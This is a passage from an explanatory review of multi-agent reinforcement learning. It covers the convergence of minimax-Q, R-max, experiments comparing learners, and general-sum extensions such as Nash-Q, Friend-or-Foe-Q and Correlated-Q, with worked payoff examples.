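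For minimax-Q, the theorem implies that the table converges to the correct Q-values with probability 1, provided that

- γ is below 1
- the rewards have finite variance and the right average for each combination of state and actions
- the next states follow the game's true transition probabilities
- the learning rates for each combination meet the same two conditions as in Watkins and Dayan's theorem

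The last condition can hold only if every combination of state, own action and opponent's action occurs infinitely often. Bowling and Veloso note that the opponent doesn't have to converge, as long as it keeps trying all its actions. The theorem therefore doesn't resolve Uther and Veloso's objection about exploration.

The theorem also gives no rate of convergence. In a state with one action for each player, a reward of 0, and no exit, the true Q-value is 0. If the estimate starts at 1, as Littman's did, with γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 1/n at the nth update, it is still about 0.23 after a million updates and takes about five billion to reach 0.1. With a learning rate of 1/n^0.75, which also satisfies the theorem's conditions, it reaches 0.1 in fewer than 2,000 updates. *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning* later supplied an upper bound on the rate for tabular Q-learning.

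The convergence result applies only to the table, and the agent's play during learning can be much worse. An agent that always moves at random can meet every condition for convergence and learn a perfect table while losing most of its games. *Convergence of On-Policy RL Algorithms* treats learning optimal values and playing optimally as separate goals, and gives examples of ways to act while learning that lead to both.

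### R-max

In *R-max*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) offered a guarantee about the rewards the agent earns while learning. They built on E3, an algorithm by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh for a single decision-maker. In E3, the agent decides at each stage whether to explore or to exploit what it knows. Brafman and Tennenholtz doubted that this would work in a game, because an adversary could steer an exploring agent away from anything new. Their agent never makes the decision explicitly. It always plays the best policy for its current model of the game, but the model is deliberately too optimistic.

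1. The agent starts with an invented model. Every entry, meaning a state together with one action for each player, pays the largest possible reward, Rmax. It then leads to an imaginary extra state that pays Rmax forever. All entries begin as "unknown".
2. The agent computes the policy that guarantees the highest average reward over the next T steps in this model. It plays that policy for T steps, or until another entry becomes known.
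3. After each move, it records the next state. The first time the players use an entry, it also replaces the invented reward with the real one.
4. Once an entry has K₁ recorded visits, the agent marks it "known" and replaces the invented transition with the observed frequencies. It then computes a new policy.

The agent must know the maximum reward, Rmax, in advance and see its opponent's actions. The mixing time T is the number of steps after which an optimal policy's average reward is within ε of its long-run level, whatever the opponent does. An agent that doesn't know T can run the algorithm with T = 1, then T = 2, and so on.

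The proof depends on the lemma that, over any T steps, either the agent's expected average reward is within α of the optimum or the agent has a probability of at least α/Rmax of reaching an unknown entry. For example, if Rmax is 40 and α is 2, an agent whose expected average reward is more than 2 below the optimum has at least a 5 per cent chance of reaching an unknown entry.

Suppose the known entries are exactly right. The model's value is then at least as high as the real game's, because its rewards are at least as high. The model and the real game differ only on paths that pass through an unknown entry, and on such a path the average rewards differ by at most Rmax. If the probability of these paths is below α/Rmax, the agent's reward in the real game falls short of the model's value by less than α. This holds against any opponent, because the model's value is a minimax value. An opponent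 can therefore keep the agent away from unknown entries only by letting it earn a near-optimal reward from the known ones.

A game with N states and k actions for each player has Nk² entries, so the agent can visit unknown entries at most Nk²K₁ times, which limits the number of stretches in which it can do badly. Brafman and Tennenholtz proved, allowing for errors in the estimated frequencies and for bad luck, that the agent's expected return comes within 2ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of steps required is polynomial in N, k, T, 1/ε and 1/δ.

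Unlike minimax-Q, R-max doesn't need the opponent to try every action. Some entries may stay unknown forever, and the agent may never find the equilibrium policy, but it will still earn nearly the value of the game or more. However, the guarantee is for undiscounted average reward, and its benchmark is the value from the worst starting state. Brafman and Tennenholtz considered the result interesting mainly for games in which every state can be reached from every other, since no learner can recover from a mistake that traps it in a bad part of the game.

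Researchers later found much tighter bounds for games that run in episodes of fixed length. Before *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Bai, Jin and Yu, 2020), the best algorithm needed a number of steps that grew as S²AB, where S is the number of states and A and B are the numbers of actions available to the two players. The paper reduced this to S(A + B), which matches the theoretical minimum apart from a factor that depends on episode length. Methods that, like minimax-Q, keep no model of the game now have such bounds too. The algorithm in *Improving Sample Efficiency of Model-Free Algorithms for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2023) needs on the order of H³SAB/ε² steps, where H is the episode length and ε the permitted error.

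### Bab and Brafman's experiments with opponents

The proofs didn't establish how well the algorithms would perform in a practical number of moves. Bab and Brafman compared three of the algorithms on fixed-sum games, in which the two players' rewards always add up to the same number. Such a game is a zero-sum game with a constant added to the payoffs, which doesn't affect how anyone should play.

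The three were minimax-Q, R-max and WoLF, short for "win or learn fast". WoLF learns Q-values for its own actions only and gradually shifts its mixed policy towards the action with the highest value. It shifts quickly when its current policy is doing worse than its average policy would, and slowly when it is doing better. WoLF is designed to find a best response to the opponent's actual play, whereas minimax-Q and R-max are designed to find the minimax policy. WoLF's convergence proof for self-play covered only repeated games with two players and two actions each.

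In the first game, an attacker on a 3-by-3 grid tries to get past a defender to the right-hand column. Reaching that column earns the attacker 40 points and the defender none, while every other move earns the attacker 15 and the defender 25. The attacker's minimax value is about 21.36 points per step, compared with about 16.25 if both players move at random. Each run lasted four million rounds.

In self-play, all three algorithms came close to the minimax value. R-max reached it within a million rounds when K₁ was 50, and WoLF within 1.5 million. Minimax-Q came within half a point of it in the first million rounds and then improved very slowly. Its defender had learned an optimal policy for the opening position, but its attacker moved right only 29 per cent of the time, whereas the optimal attacker moves right 49 per cent of the time and otherwise up or down.

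When minimax-Q attacked R-max, minimax-Q's score rose quickly for 50,000 to 100,000 rounds and then fell to about 17, barely better than random play. R-max was exploring early on, which let minimax-Q score with poor policies. By the time R-max defended properly, minimax-Q was exploring less and its learning rates had fallen too far to correct those policies. WoLF did much better against R-max and earned more than the minimax value while R-max was still learning.

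A second game, on a 5-by-2 grid, could mislead learners that explore at random. The attacker earned 100 points for attacking in the top row, and the reward rose row by row to 200 at the bottom, but random exploration was likely to find the top rows first. With both players in the middle row, the optimal attacker always moves down. R-max with K₁ = 50 learned to do so every time in self-play, and WoLF 94 per cent of the time. Minimax-Q's attacker moved up 65 per cent of the time, and its defender 90 per cent.

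The intermediate rewards helped WoLF by leading it down the grid. When Bab and Brafman cut the rewards in the second and third rows to 100, WoLF learned more slowly. As an attacker against R-max, it now received less than the minimax value until the two converged.

In a third game, a tagger chased an escaper on a small grid where moves succeeded only 60 per cent of the time. Minimax-Q did much better in this game, coming close to the minimax value in self-play within 600,000 rounds, because the random moves took it to positions it would not otherwise have explored.

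Bab and Brafman concluded that WoLF was the best choice against unfamiliar opponents and that aiming for a best response makes learning more efficient. Their evidence against minimax-Q is weaker than it looks, because they started its Q-values at 0. The true Q-values in the first game were around 1,000, since every move earned points and the discount factor was 0.98. Minimax-Q therefore rated untried moves far too low, while R-max rated them as the best available. Bab and Brafman acknowledged that the low starting values might explain the poor results, but considered 0 the least biased choice without prior knowledge of the rewards. Their experiments don't separate the effect of the starting values from that of the minimax rule.

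R-max, by contrast, needed far fewer visits in practice than its theory required. The first game has 48 states. With a mixing time of 10, say, and a permitted error of half a point, Brafman and Tennenholtz's formula for K₁, the required number of visits to each entry, gives about 3.6 quadrillion. Bab and Brafman used 50 and still obtained an optimal opening policy, although only 838 of the game's 1,200 entries were known at the end.

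### The same test with partners

Bab and Brafman also tested common-payoff games, where they compared R-max with two different algorithms, FriendQ and OAL. FriendQ replaces the minimax value in the update with the maximum over all players' joint actions. OAL learns a model of the game and chooses among equally good joint actions based on a sample of recent play. R-max treats the team as a single decision-maker and breaks ties using an agreed order.

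In one game, two agents had to reach their goal squares, which took at least four steps and could be done optimally in 11 ways. In another, they had to move an object too heavy for one agent. Taking it to the left corner earned 27 points in three steps, while taking it to the right corner earned 80 points in eight steps, a slightly higher average per step. The table shows how many of 100 trials ended with an optimal policy when moves always succeeded.

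| Algorithm | Reaching the goals | Moving the object |
|---|---|---|
| FriendQ, agents explore separately | 49 | 0 |
| FriendQ, agents explore together | 100 | 100 |
| OAL, Boltzmann exploration | 49 | 1 |
| R-max | 100 | 100 |

Agents that explored separately usually found the left corner first and stayed with it. To find the better corner, both had to depart from their usual behaviour at the same time for long enough to move the object there. FriendQ's convergence theorem still applies to agents that explore separately forever, but 30 million rounds were not enough for them to converge.

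Coordinated exploration works only if the partner uses the same method. When Bab and Brafman paired different algorithms, FriendQ with OAL did best by a wide margin, averaging 4.7 of about 5 possible points per step in the goal game with unreliable moves. Pairs that included R-max did much worse. An R-max agent plays its part of a joint plan and relies on its partner to do the same, and Bab and Brafman judged it "completely inadequate" for cooperation among agents with different algorithms. R-max's guarantee holds against an opponent using any algorithm, but in a common-payoff game it depends on the partner following the same plan.

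## How much of 1990s multi-agent learning was zero-sum

Research on cooperating reinforcement learners is older than minimax-Q, although some of the record supports the view that multi-agent learning began with zero-sum games and later spread to other kinds. By 1996 researchers had a convergence proof for zero-sum Markov games and nothing as general for games with mixed interests.

### Game-playing programs

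The most famous learning program of the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, played backgammon, a zero-sum game. It trained by playing against itself, using a neural network to estimate the chance of winning from any position. After each move it adjusted its estimate for the previous position towards its estimate for the new one, much as Q-learning adjusts a table entry. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Panait and Luke, 2003) ranks the program among the best backgammon players in the world. The paper also mentions learners for checkers, chess, Go, Othello, poker and half a dozen other games, and calls game-playing an important class of competitive learning problem.

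Anyone who knew multi-agent learning only through its successes would therefore have associated it with competitive games. But TD-Gammon came before minimax-Q and did not draw on it. Because backgammon players take turns, TD-Gammon also did not need randomized strategies or linear programs.

### Hunters, blocks and elevators

A year before Littman's paper, Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained hunters to catch randomly moving prey on a grid. Each hunter could see only the nearest prey, and only within a limited distance. The hunters learned by ordinary Q-learning, with a reward for each capture and a small penalty for each move without one. Tan wanted to know whether cooperating hunters do better than the same number of hunters learning alone, and what drawbacks cooperation has.

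Hunters benefited from sharing what they saw only if they could see far enough. Each of two hunters relied on its partner's report when it saw no prey itself. The pair caught prey faster than independent hunters when they had long sight, but with the shortest sight they did worse in training and no better afterwards, because a short-sighted hunter couldn't stay with the prey long enough for its partner to learn to catch up.

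Sharing experience made learning faster but did not change the hunters' final skill. Tan let hunters share one policy, average their separate policies at intervals, or replay records of their partner's successful hunts. All three methods beat learning alone in the early trials, and none was clearly best. Replaying an expert's hunts worked better than any of the three.

In the last experiment, it took two hunters to capture a prey. Independent hunters tended to head straight for a prey, and when the grid had two prey, they failed whenever they chased different ones. Tan then added the partner's relative position to what each hunter perceived. This greatly increased the number of states, so the hunters learned more slowly at first, but they soon overtook the independent ones. Hunters that also shared what they saw were even slower at first but performed best in the end. Cooperating hunters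 did better than independent ones even with a single prey, which suggested to Tan that they had learned to herd it.

This last task is a common-payoff game, since the two hunters share all rewards and penalties. The earlier tasks with two hunters are not, because only the hunter that makes the capture earns the reward, so the two are partly rivals. Tan called hunters cooperative if they shared information, whatever their rewards. In the 2005 version of *Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Panait and Luke recommend a similarly loose definition, calling learning cooperative if the experimenter intends to encourage cooperation. Much of the "cooperative" literature therefore falls outside the common-payoff class, though that doesn't make it zero-sum.

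In 1994, Sandip Sen, Mahendra Sekaran and John Hale had two agents learn to push a block along a given path without communicating. Each learned by reinforcement and knew nothing about the other. Even so, they learned complementary policies. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2003) cites this experiment as an example of the simplest extension of Q-learning, in which each learner treats its environment as passive, an approach Littman called solipsistic. A companion paper, Sekaran and Sen's *Multi-Agent Learning in Non-Cooperative Domains*, extended this approach to agents with conflicting goals.

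Robert Crites and Andrew Barto used a team of Q-learners to control the elevators in a simulated ten-storey building. Each learner ran one of four cars, and all of them received the same reward signal, based on how long passengers waited. Together they outperformed the best conventional controllers that Crites and Barto knew of. The shared signal didn't separate the effect of one car from the effects of the others, a difficulty that doesn't arise in a zero-sum game between two players.

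### Independent and joint-action learners

In 1998, Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier took a more theoretical approach to cooperation, comparing two kinds of Q-learner in repeated common-payoff games. An independent learner keeps one value for each of its own actions. A joint-action learner keeps one for each combination of its own and its partner's actions, and also counts how often its partner has chosen each action. Like Uther and Veloso's counting learner, it uses these frequencies to predict the partner's next move and prefers the action with the highest average value.

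Observing the partner does not guarantee coordination. *A comprehensive survey of multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Buşoniu, Babuška and De Schutter, 2008) gives the example of two robots that must pass an obstacle while staying in formation. Each can go left, straight on or right, and both receive the payoff in the table.

| | Robot 2 left | Robot 2 straight | Robot 2 right |
|---|---|---|---|
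| **Robot 1 left** | 10 | −5 | 0 |
| **Robot 1 straight** | −5 | −10 | −5 |
| **Robot 1 right** | −10 | −5 | 10 |

Suppose both robots are joint-action learners who already know this table, and each starts as if it had seen its partner take each action once. Robot 1 expects an average of 5/3 from going left, −20/3 from going straight and −5/3 from going right, so it goes left. Robot 2 does the same calculation for its own actions and goes right. The robots pass on different sides, break formation and earn 0.

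After that round, left and right each have an expected payoff of 1.25 for both robots. If both stick to their previous choice, they break formation again, and each then has enough evidence to change sides. They change at the same time, collide and earn −10. The collision makes both change back, and the pattern of two broken formations and one collision repeats for as long as they follow the rule. They average −3.33 a round when 10 is available, even though they know the payoffs, observe each other perfectly and have the same goal.

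A little randomness fixes this. If each robot tosses a coin whenever two actions look equally good, the robots have an even chance of picking the same side, and once they do, both will stay there. Claus and Boutilier's learners explored at random, so they could escape such cycles. Claus and Boutilier conjectured that both kinds of learner would reach an equilibrium in common-payoff games if exploration gradually decreased but, as Shoham and colleagues point out, did not formally prove it.

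The learners may still reach a poor equilibrium. In one of Claus and Boutilier's test games, each player has three actions:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 10 | 0 | k |
| **Second** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Third** | k | 0 | 10 |

Here k is zero or negative. With a partner who is still choosing at random, the first and third actions each average (10 + k)/3, while the second averages 2/3. If k is below −8, the second action looks best to both players, and they tend to settle on a payoff of 2. An independent learner has the same bias, because it values each action by averaging over its partner's past choices. Claus and Boutilier found that heavier penalties made the better equilibria harder to reach, and proposed more optimistic exploration that gives extra weight to actions that could lead to a good joint result.

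Minimax reasoning would not help in this game. With k = −100, a minimax player always chooses the second action, because either of the others risks a loss of 100. That action guarantees only 0 and never earns more than 2. Researchers studying cooperative games had a different problem from Littman's and needed different methods.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In 1996, Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites studied the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game of partial conflict. They remarked that most multi-agent reinforcement learning had dealt with either teams or zero-sum games. This suggests that researchers had neglected the games between those two extremes, rather than cooperative games.

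Some of Sandholm and Crites's Q-learners played against tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier and a discount factor of 0.9, always cooperating with tit-for-tat earns a discounted total of 30. Always defecting earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later one, for a total of 14, and alternating between defection and cooperation earns 26.3. Since tit-for-tat never changes its rule, a learner that remembers the previous round faces an ordinary MDP, and these learners all found the best reply, which is to always cooperate.

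Two Q-learners playing each other had much more difficulty, because each kept changing while the other learned. Those that remembered more past rounds, stored their values in tables rather than neural networks and explored for longer did best. A minimax learner would have avoided this difficulty, but it would always defect, because defection guarantees at least 1 a round and cooperation can earn 0. Against tit-for-tat it would earn 14, less than half of what was available.

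### Counting in the surveys

In 2000, Peter Stone and Manuela Veloso surveyed multi-agent systems from the perspective of machine learning. According to Panait and Luke, Stone and Veloso divided the field into four groups, based on whether the agents were all of one type and whether they communicated. They did not make opposed interests one of the main divisions, though one would expect that if the zero-sum game had been the field's usual starting point.

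Panait and Luke's 2005 survey deals mainly with cooperative learning. They described the literature on it as large, and they list more than 300 references. Shoham and colleagues estimated in 2003 that AI researchers had written only a couple of dozen papers on reinforcement learning in Markov games. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Panait and Luke included robotics and evolutionary methods, which improve a population of candidate behaviours by selection and mutation, and some of their references are general background. But even after a large allowance for these differences, the Markov-game papers are a small part of the whole.

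Buşoniu and colleagues sorted 22 algorithms and algorithm families by the type of game each was meant for. The "mixed" type places no restriction on the players' interests.

| Type of game | Entries | First published in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Fully cooperative | 5 | Joint-action learners (1998) |
| Fully competitive | 1 | Minimax-Q (1994) |
| Mixed | 16 | Nash-Q (1998) |

Most of these algorithms date from 2000 or later, so the ratio of one competitive entry to 21 others is weak evidence about the 1990s. The three from that decade are one of each type. The count also better reflects which problems were unsolved than which work was influential, since researchers had little reason to keep inventing algorithms for a case that minimax-Q already handled in principle. One of the 16 mixed entries, single-agent reinforcement learning applied unchanged, represents a great many separate studies.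 Buşoniu and colleagues note that practitioners preferred such methods for real-life tasks.

Their review of applications is better evidence of what people worked on. Teams of robots were the most popular application, with tasks such as exploring an area, moving heavy objects and surrounding prey. Network routing and elevator scheduling were also cooperative. Automated trading involved rivals, but buyers and sellers can both gain from a trade, so it isn't zero-sum either. Robot soccer is the main exception, and it combines opposition between teams with cooperation within each team.

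In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Allan Dafoe and colleagues argued more broadly that AI research has leaned towards zero-sum games. They pointed to celebrated game-playing programs, such as those for chess, Go and poker. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but the famous victories in Go and poker came two decades later. These examples are good evidence of which achievements attracted attention, but they don't show what most researchers were doing, especially in the 1990s, when the surveys show so much work on teams.

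### What later algorithms took from minimax-Q

The claim is more accurate for the couple of dozen papers on Markov games. Shoham and colleagues describe the main algorithms in this line of work as variations on a single update. Each algorithm stores Q-values for combinations of actions, as minimax-Q does, but they differ in how they calculate the value of the next state.

In the stage game from the earlier worked update, the agent's first action is worth 2 or 0 and its second 0 or 1, depending on the other player's choice. Minimax-Q gives this state a value of 2/3, the most the agent can guarantee. Friend-Q gives it 2, the highest payoff in the table. A joint-action learner that considers the other player's two actions equally likely gives it 1, the average payoff of the agent's first action. Nash-Q uses the agent's payoff in a Nash equilibrium, which the agent can't work out without also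 knowing the other player's payoffs.

Buşoniu and colleagues find the same structure in a group of algorithms for mixed games, which differ from minimax-Q only in how they solve each stage game. The designers of these algorithms dropped Littman's assumption that the players' interests are opposed, but kept his procedure of solving the stage game in each state and passing a single number back to the state before. That number is well defined in a zero-sum game, but in the robots' game it could be 10 or much lower, depending on which equilibrium the algorithm selects. The procedure does not ensure that two learners will select the same equilibrium.

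## Attempts to extend Q-learning to general-sum games, 1998 to 2005

Minimax-Q can run in any two-player Markov game, because the agent needs only its own rewards and the other player's actions. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it learns to defect. The game has one state, so an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 ends up with four Q-values:

| Agent's Q-values | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
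|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 12 | 9 |
| **Defect** | 14 | 10 |

Cooperating guarantees the agent 9 and defecting guarantees it 10, so it defects. Two such learners each earn 1 a round, for a discounted total of 10. If both cooperated, each would earn 3 a round, for a discounted total of 30.

Minimax-Q still converges in this game, but it guards against a partner who gains nothing from hurting the agent. Shoham and colleagues write that minimax-Q is "no longer well motivated" in general-sum games.

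Mutual defection is at least an equilibrium. Two minimax policies need not even be that. Suppose that the two friends who want to meet now disagree about where. The first, who picks the row, prefers the café, and the second prefers the station:

| Meeting with different tastes (general-sum) | Café | Station |
|---|---|---|
| **Café** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Station** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

To maximize their guaranteed averages, the first friend goes to the café a third of the time and the second goes two thirds of the time. Each then averages 2/3. But if the second friend keeps doing this, the first could average 4/3 by always going to the café.

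### Nash-Q and the choice among equilibria

Hu and Wellman (1998), in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the minimax value with the value of a Nash equilibrium. Their learner keeps a Q-table for every player, so it must see everyone's rewards as well as everyone's actions. In Littman's soccer game it would need two tables of 19,000 entries. After each move from s to s′, the learner

1. treats all the players' Q-values for s′ as the payoffs of a stage game,
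2. finds a Nash equilibrium of that stage game, and
3. changes each player i's entry for the joint action a that the players have just taken:

Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − α) Qᵢ(s, a) + α (rᵢ + γ Nashᵢ(s′))

Here Nashᵢ(s′) is player i's expected payoff in the chosen equilibrium. In a zero-sum game this payoff equals the minimax value, so Nash-Q makes the same update as minimax-Q.

Elsewhere, Nashᵢ(s′) depends on which equilibrium the learner finds. The friends' game has three equilibria. Both going to the café is worth 2 to the first friend, and both going to the station is worth 1. In the third, each friend goes to their favourite place with probability 2/3, which is worth 2/3 to each. The second friend expects 2/3 from either the café (2/3 × 1) or the station (1/3 × 2), so has no reason to change, and by symmetry neither does the first.

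The choice of equilibrium also affects the policy in earlier states. Suppose the first friend can stay at home for a reward of 1.2 or go out and play the meeting game one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, going out is worth 1.8, 0.9 or 0.6, depending on the equilibrium, so the first friend should go out only if the second will come to the café.

If each friend's learner picks the equilibrium that its owner likes best, one goes to the café and the other to the station, and both earn 0. Further experience doesn't correct this, because the update uses the equilibrium payoff for the next state, whatever the players do there. The value of going out in the first friend's table therefore stays at 1.8.

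Hu and Wellman acknowledged the difficulty in 1998. They presented their algorithm as useful when a game has a unique Nash equilibrium, and recommended combining it with other learning techniques when there are several. Shoham and colleagues objected that players facing several equally good equilibria would need an "oracle" to coordinate their choices, and asked why players with an oracle would use learning to coordinate.

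Nash-Q also fails to produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma when there is only a single state. Mutual defection is then the only equilibrium of the stage game, so Nash-Q learners defect as minimax learners do. Cooperation requires memory. If the state records what both players did in the previous round, they can follow the rule of cooperating only if both cooperated last time. Against this rule, as against tit-for-tat, steady cooperation earns 30 and steady defection 14. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, but so is permanent defection, and the learners again have to choose between them.

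### The convergence theorem and Bowling's correction

Hu and Wellman proved that Nash-Q converges under specified conditions. Besides the usual requirements on exploration and learning rates, every stage game that arises during learning must have an equilibrium with one of two properties, and so must the stage games defined by the final Q-values:

- a global optimum, where no joint strategy would give any player more
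- a saddle point, where no player would lose if the other deviated

Each property removes the ambiguity about the value. All global optima give a player the same payoff, the largest entry in that player's table. At a saddle point, a player's payoff is the minimax value. The other player can't lower it by deviating, so the player's strategy guarantees at least that much. No strategy can guarantee more, because the player is already making a best response.

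The prisoner's dilemma has a saddle point at mutual defection, since a player whose partner switches to cooperation gets 5 instead of 1. The original meeting game, where both friends prefer the café, has a global optimum. The version with different tastes has neither. Meeting at the café is not a global optimum, because the second friend would rather meet at the station, and it is not a saddle point, because the first friend would lose 2 if the second went to the station. The mixed equilibrium does not qualify either, because if either friend always goes to their own favourite place, the other does worse.

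In *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling (2000) found a gap in the proof that Nash-Q converges. The proof relied on a lemma that the Nash-Q update, like the minimax-Q update, is a contraction with factor γ. The proof of the lemma didn't cover the case where the true stage game has a saddle point but the learner's estimate of it has a global optimum.

Bowling's counterexample has a starting state with no choices, which leads to a single stage game, after which nothing more happens. His payoffs contain a small number ε. With ε = 0.1, they are as follows, with the first player's payoff first:

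| Outcome of the stage game | True payoffs | Learner's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1, 1 | 1.1, 1.1 |
| First cooperates, second defects | 0.8, 1.1 | 0.9, 1 |
| First defects, second cooperates | 1.1, 0.8 | 1, 0.9 |
| Both defect | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.8 |

Every estimated payoff is wrong by exactly 0.1. The true game is a mild prisoner's dilemma whose only equilibrium is mutual defection, a saddle point worth 0.9. In the estimated game, cooperating is the better reply to either action, so the only equilibrium is mutual cooperation, a global optimum worth 1.1. The errors of 0.1 in the payoffs therefore produce an error of 0.2 in the value, which can't happen in a zero-sum game.

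With γ = 0.9, the correct Q-value for the starting state is 0.81, but the update gives 0.99. The error is 0.18, which exceeds the lemma's bound of 0.09 on any error after the update.

Nash-Q would still learn this particular game. The stage game's entries depend only on immediate rewards, so they become correct with experience, and the starting state's entry then becomes correct too. Bowling had refuted the lemma but had not shown that Nash-Q fails to learn this game. In games that return to earlier states, however, an error can spread through the table and back to the entries it came from, and without a contraction the proof does not ensure that such errors disappear over time.

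Bowling repaired the lemma by requiring either that every stage game have a global optimum, both during learning and at the end, or that every one have a saddle point. He pointed out that this doesn't really guarantee convergence, because a table that meets the condition now may fail to meet it after the next update, and the property must also match that of the final Q-values, which the learner doesn't know. He found some general-sum games easy to learn, including fully collaborative games and those that players can solve by repeatedly eliminating dominated actions, which are worse than some alternative whatever the other players do.

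Games that are neither common-payoff nor zero-sum can also have global optima or saddle points, but Shoham and colleagues thought natural examples were hard to find.

### Two grid games

*Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Hu and Wellman, 2003), the journal version of the work, tested whether the method needs these conditions in practice. In both test games, two agents start in the bottom corners of a 3-by-3 grid and earn 100 points for reaching a goal in the top row. They bounce back if they try to enter the same square, and the game ends as soon as either agent reaches its goal.

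In the first game, each agent heads for the diagonally opposite corner, which takes at least four moves. Several pairs of routes let both arrive at the same time without colliding, and these pairs all have the same value. The game has just one equilibrium Q-function, or complete set of equilibrium Q-values.

The second game has three equilibrium Q-functions. Both agents have the same goal, in the middle of the top row, and the sure way to reach it in three moves is through the middle square of the bottom row. Only one agent can enter that square at a time. The other can try to go straight up through a barrier that stops half of all attempts. Leaving discounting aside, the agent that gets the middle square earns 100 points, and the other earns 50 on average, because a single failed attempt makes it too late. Each agent prefers the equilibrium in which the other tries the barrier.

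The stage games that arose during learning violated the theorem's conditions in both grid games. Nash-Q still converged every time in the first game but sometimes failed to converge in the second. The conditions are therefore sufficient for convergence but not necessary. Two small games can't show how often Nash-Q works in general, but the failures occurred in the game with several equilibria, where one would expect them.

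Hu and Wellman also compared Nash-Q with single-agent Q-learning. Agents were more likely to reach a jointly optimal path with Nash-Q, and when at least one of the two agents used it, both did better than two single-agent learners. A version of Nash-Q that learned while playing and balanced exploration against exploitation did better still. Part of Nash-Q's advantage over single-agent learning may come from the extra information it uses, since a Nash-Q agent observes its partner's actions and rewards and a single-agent learner uses neither. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of aiming for an equilibrium.

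### Friend-or-Foe-Q

In *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, Littman (2001) turned the two conditions of the Nash-Q theorem into two explicit update rules. The learner must know in advance whether the other player is a friend or a foe. With a friend, it values the next state at the largest entry in its own table, and with a foe, it updates as minimax-Q does. Shoham and colleagues found it more informative to regard the method as two algorithms, each for a special class of games.

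Neither rule requires the learner to track the other player's rewards or find a Nash equilibrium. Both are non-expansions, so under Littman and Szepesvári's theorem the table converges in any game. The rule is fixed from the start, so the learner cannot switch between two kinds of equilibrium as it does in Bowling's example.

However, a learner can converge to incorrect values. Suppose two Friend-Q learners play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each learner's largest payoff is 5, for defecting while the other cooperates, so each learns a value of 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 and defects. Because both defect, each earns a discounted total of only 10. Foe-Q also defects, but its learned value is 10, which is correct.

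In the game between friends with different tastes, Friend-Q assigns the meeting a value of 2 for each friend, but its policies take them to different places. Foe-Q produces the minimax policies, and the first friend could gain by deviating from them. Friend-or-Foe-Q is therefore reliable in games close to the common-payoff and zero-sum cases, but leaves the general-sum games between them unsolved.

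### Correlated-Q

Amy Greenwald and Keith Hall's *Correlated-Q Learning* (2003) replaced the Nash equilibrium with the correlated equilibrium, a broader notion that lets players coordinate through a shared random signal.

Imagine a referee who draws a joint action from a distribution π that everyone knows, and privately tells each player only that player's part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying. Formally, for every action a that the referee may recommend to player i, and every alternative a′,

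Σ π(a, o) Qᵢ(a, o) ≥ Σ π(a, o) Qᵢ(a′, o), summed over the other players' actions o

The friends could toss a fair coin and both go to the café on heads and the station on tails. On heads, each knows that the other is going to the café, so going to the station instead would earn 0. Each friend averages 1.5, compared with 2/3 in the mixed Nash equilibrium, and neither is always favoured.

Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, one in which the players' actions are independent. Dropping the independence requirement makes an equilibrium much easier to compute. The conditions above are linear in π, so linear programming can find a correlated equilibrium, as it finds the minimax policy in minimax-Q. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game is harder, and Nash-Q must do so after every move.

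Most games have more correlated equilibria than Nash equilibria, which makes the selection problem worse. Greenwald and Hall proposed four selection rules, and the friends' game shows how they differ:

| Selection rule | What it maximises | Result in the friends' game |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The sum of the payoffs | Any lottery between café and station, since the sum is always 3 |
| Egalitarian | The smallest payoff | The fair coin, worth 1.5 to each |
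| Plutocratic | The largest payoff | Always the café or always the station |
| Dictatorial | The payoff of one particular player | That player's favourite place |

The last two names come from later work. Greenwald and Hall first called the plutocratic rule "republican". Their fourth rule, "libertarian", let each player select the equilibrium best for itself, so in this game the friends go to different places.

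Learners that share a rule must also break ties in the same way, because the utilitarian and plutocratic rules leave ties here. None of the rules avoids the sudden jump in Bowling's counterexample. The true and estimated stage games there each have only one correlated equilibrium, so the choice of rule has no effect, and the value still moves by twice the error in the payoffs.

Greenwald and Hall tested the four variants on grid games like Hu and Wellman's and on a smaller version of Littman's soccer. All four converged to equilibrium policies. The soccer result adds little to what minimax-Q had already achieved, because every correlated equilibrium of a zero-sum game has exactly the minimax value. Either player can ignore the referee and play the minimax strategy, which guarantees at least that player's minimax value on average. Obeying must therefore give each player at least as much, and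 since the payoffs sum to zero, neither can get more. The grid games were a better test, but they were again small.

Two years later, Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich (2005) proved in *Correlated Q-Learning* that certain variants converge, but their proof covers only zero-sum and common-payoff games.

Shoham and colleagues accepted the assumption of a shared signal but doubted that agents in a given situation would have access to the particular signal the algorithm had computed. They also noted that the learners in the simulations seemed to converge to ordinary Nash equilibria, in which the players' actions were uncorrelated.

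### Two games with the same Q-values

Nash-Q and Correlated-Q both compute a policy for each state from the Q-values alone. In 2005, Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman proved in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* that this can't work in general, even when the Q-values are exactly right.

Their example has two states, two players and no chance events. In state 1 only player 1 has a choice, and in state 2 only player 2 does. The player whose turn it is can "keep", which leaves the game in the same state, or "send", which moves it to the other state. The discount factor is 3/4.

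| Move | Player 1's reward | Player 2's reward |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, keep | 1 | 0 |
| State 1, send | 0 | 3 |
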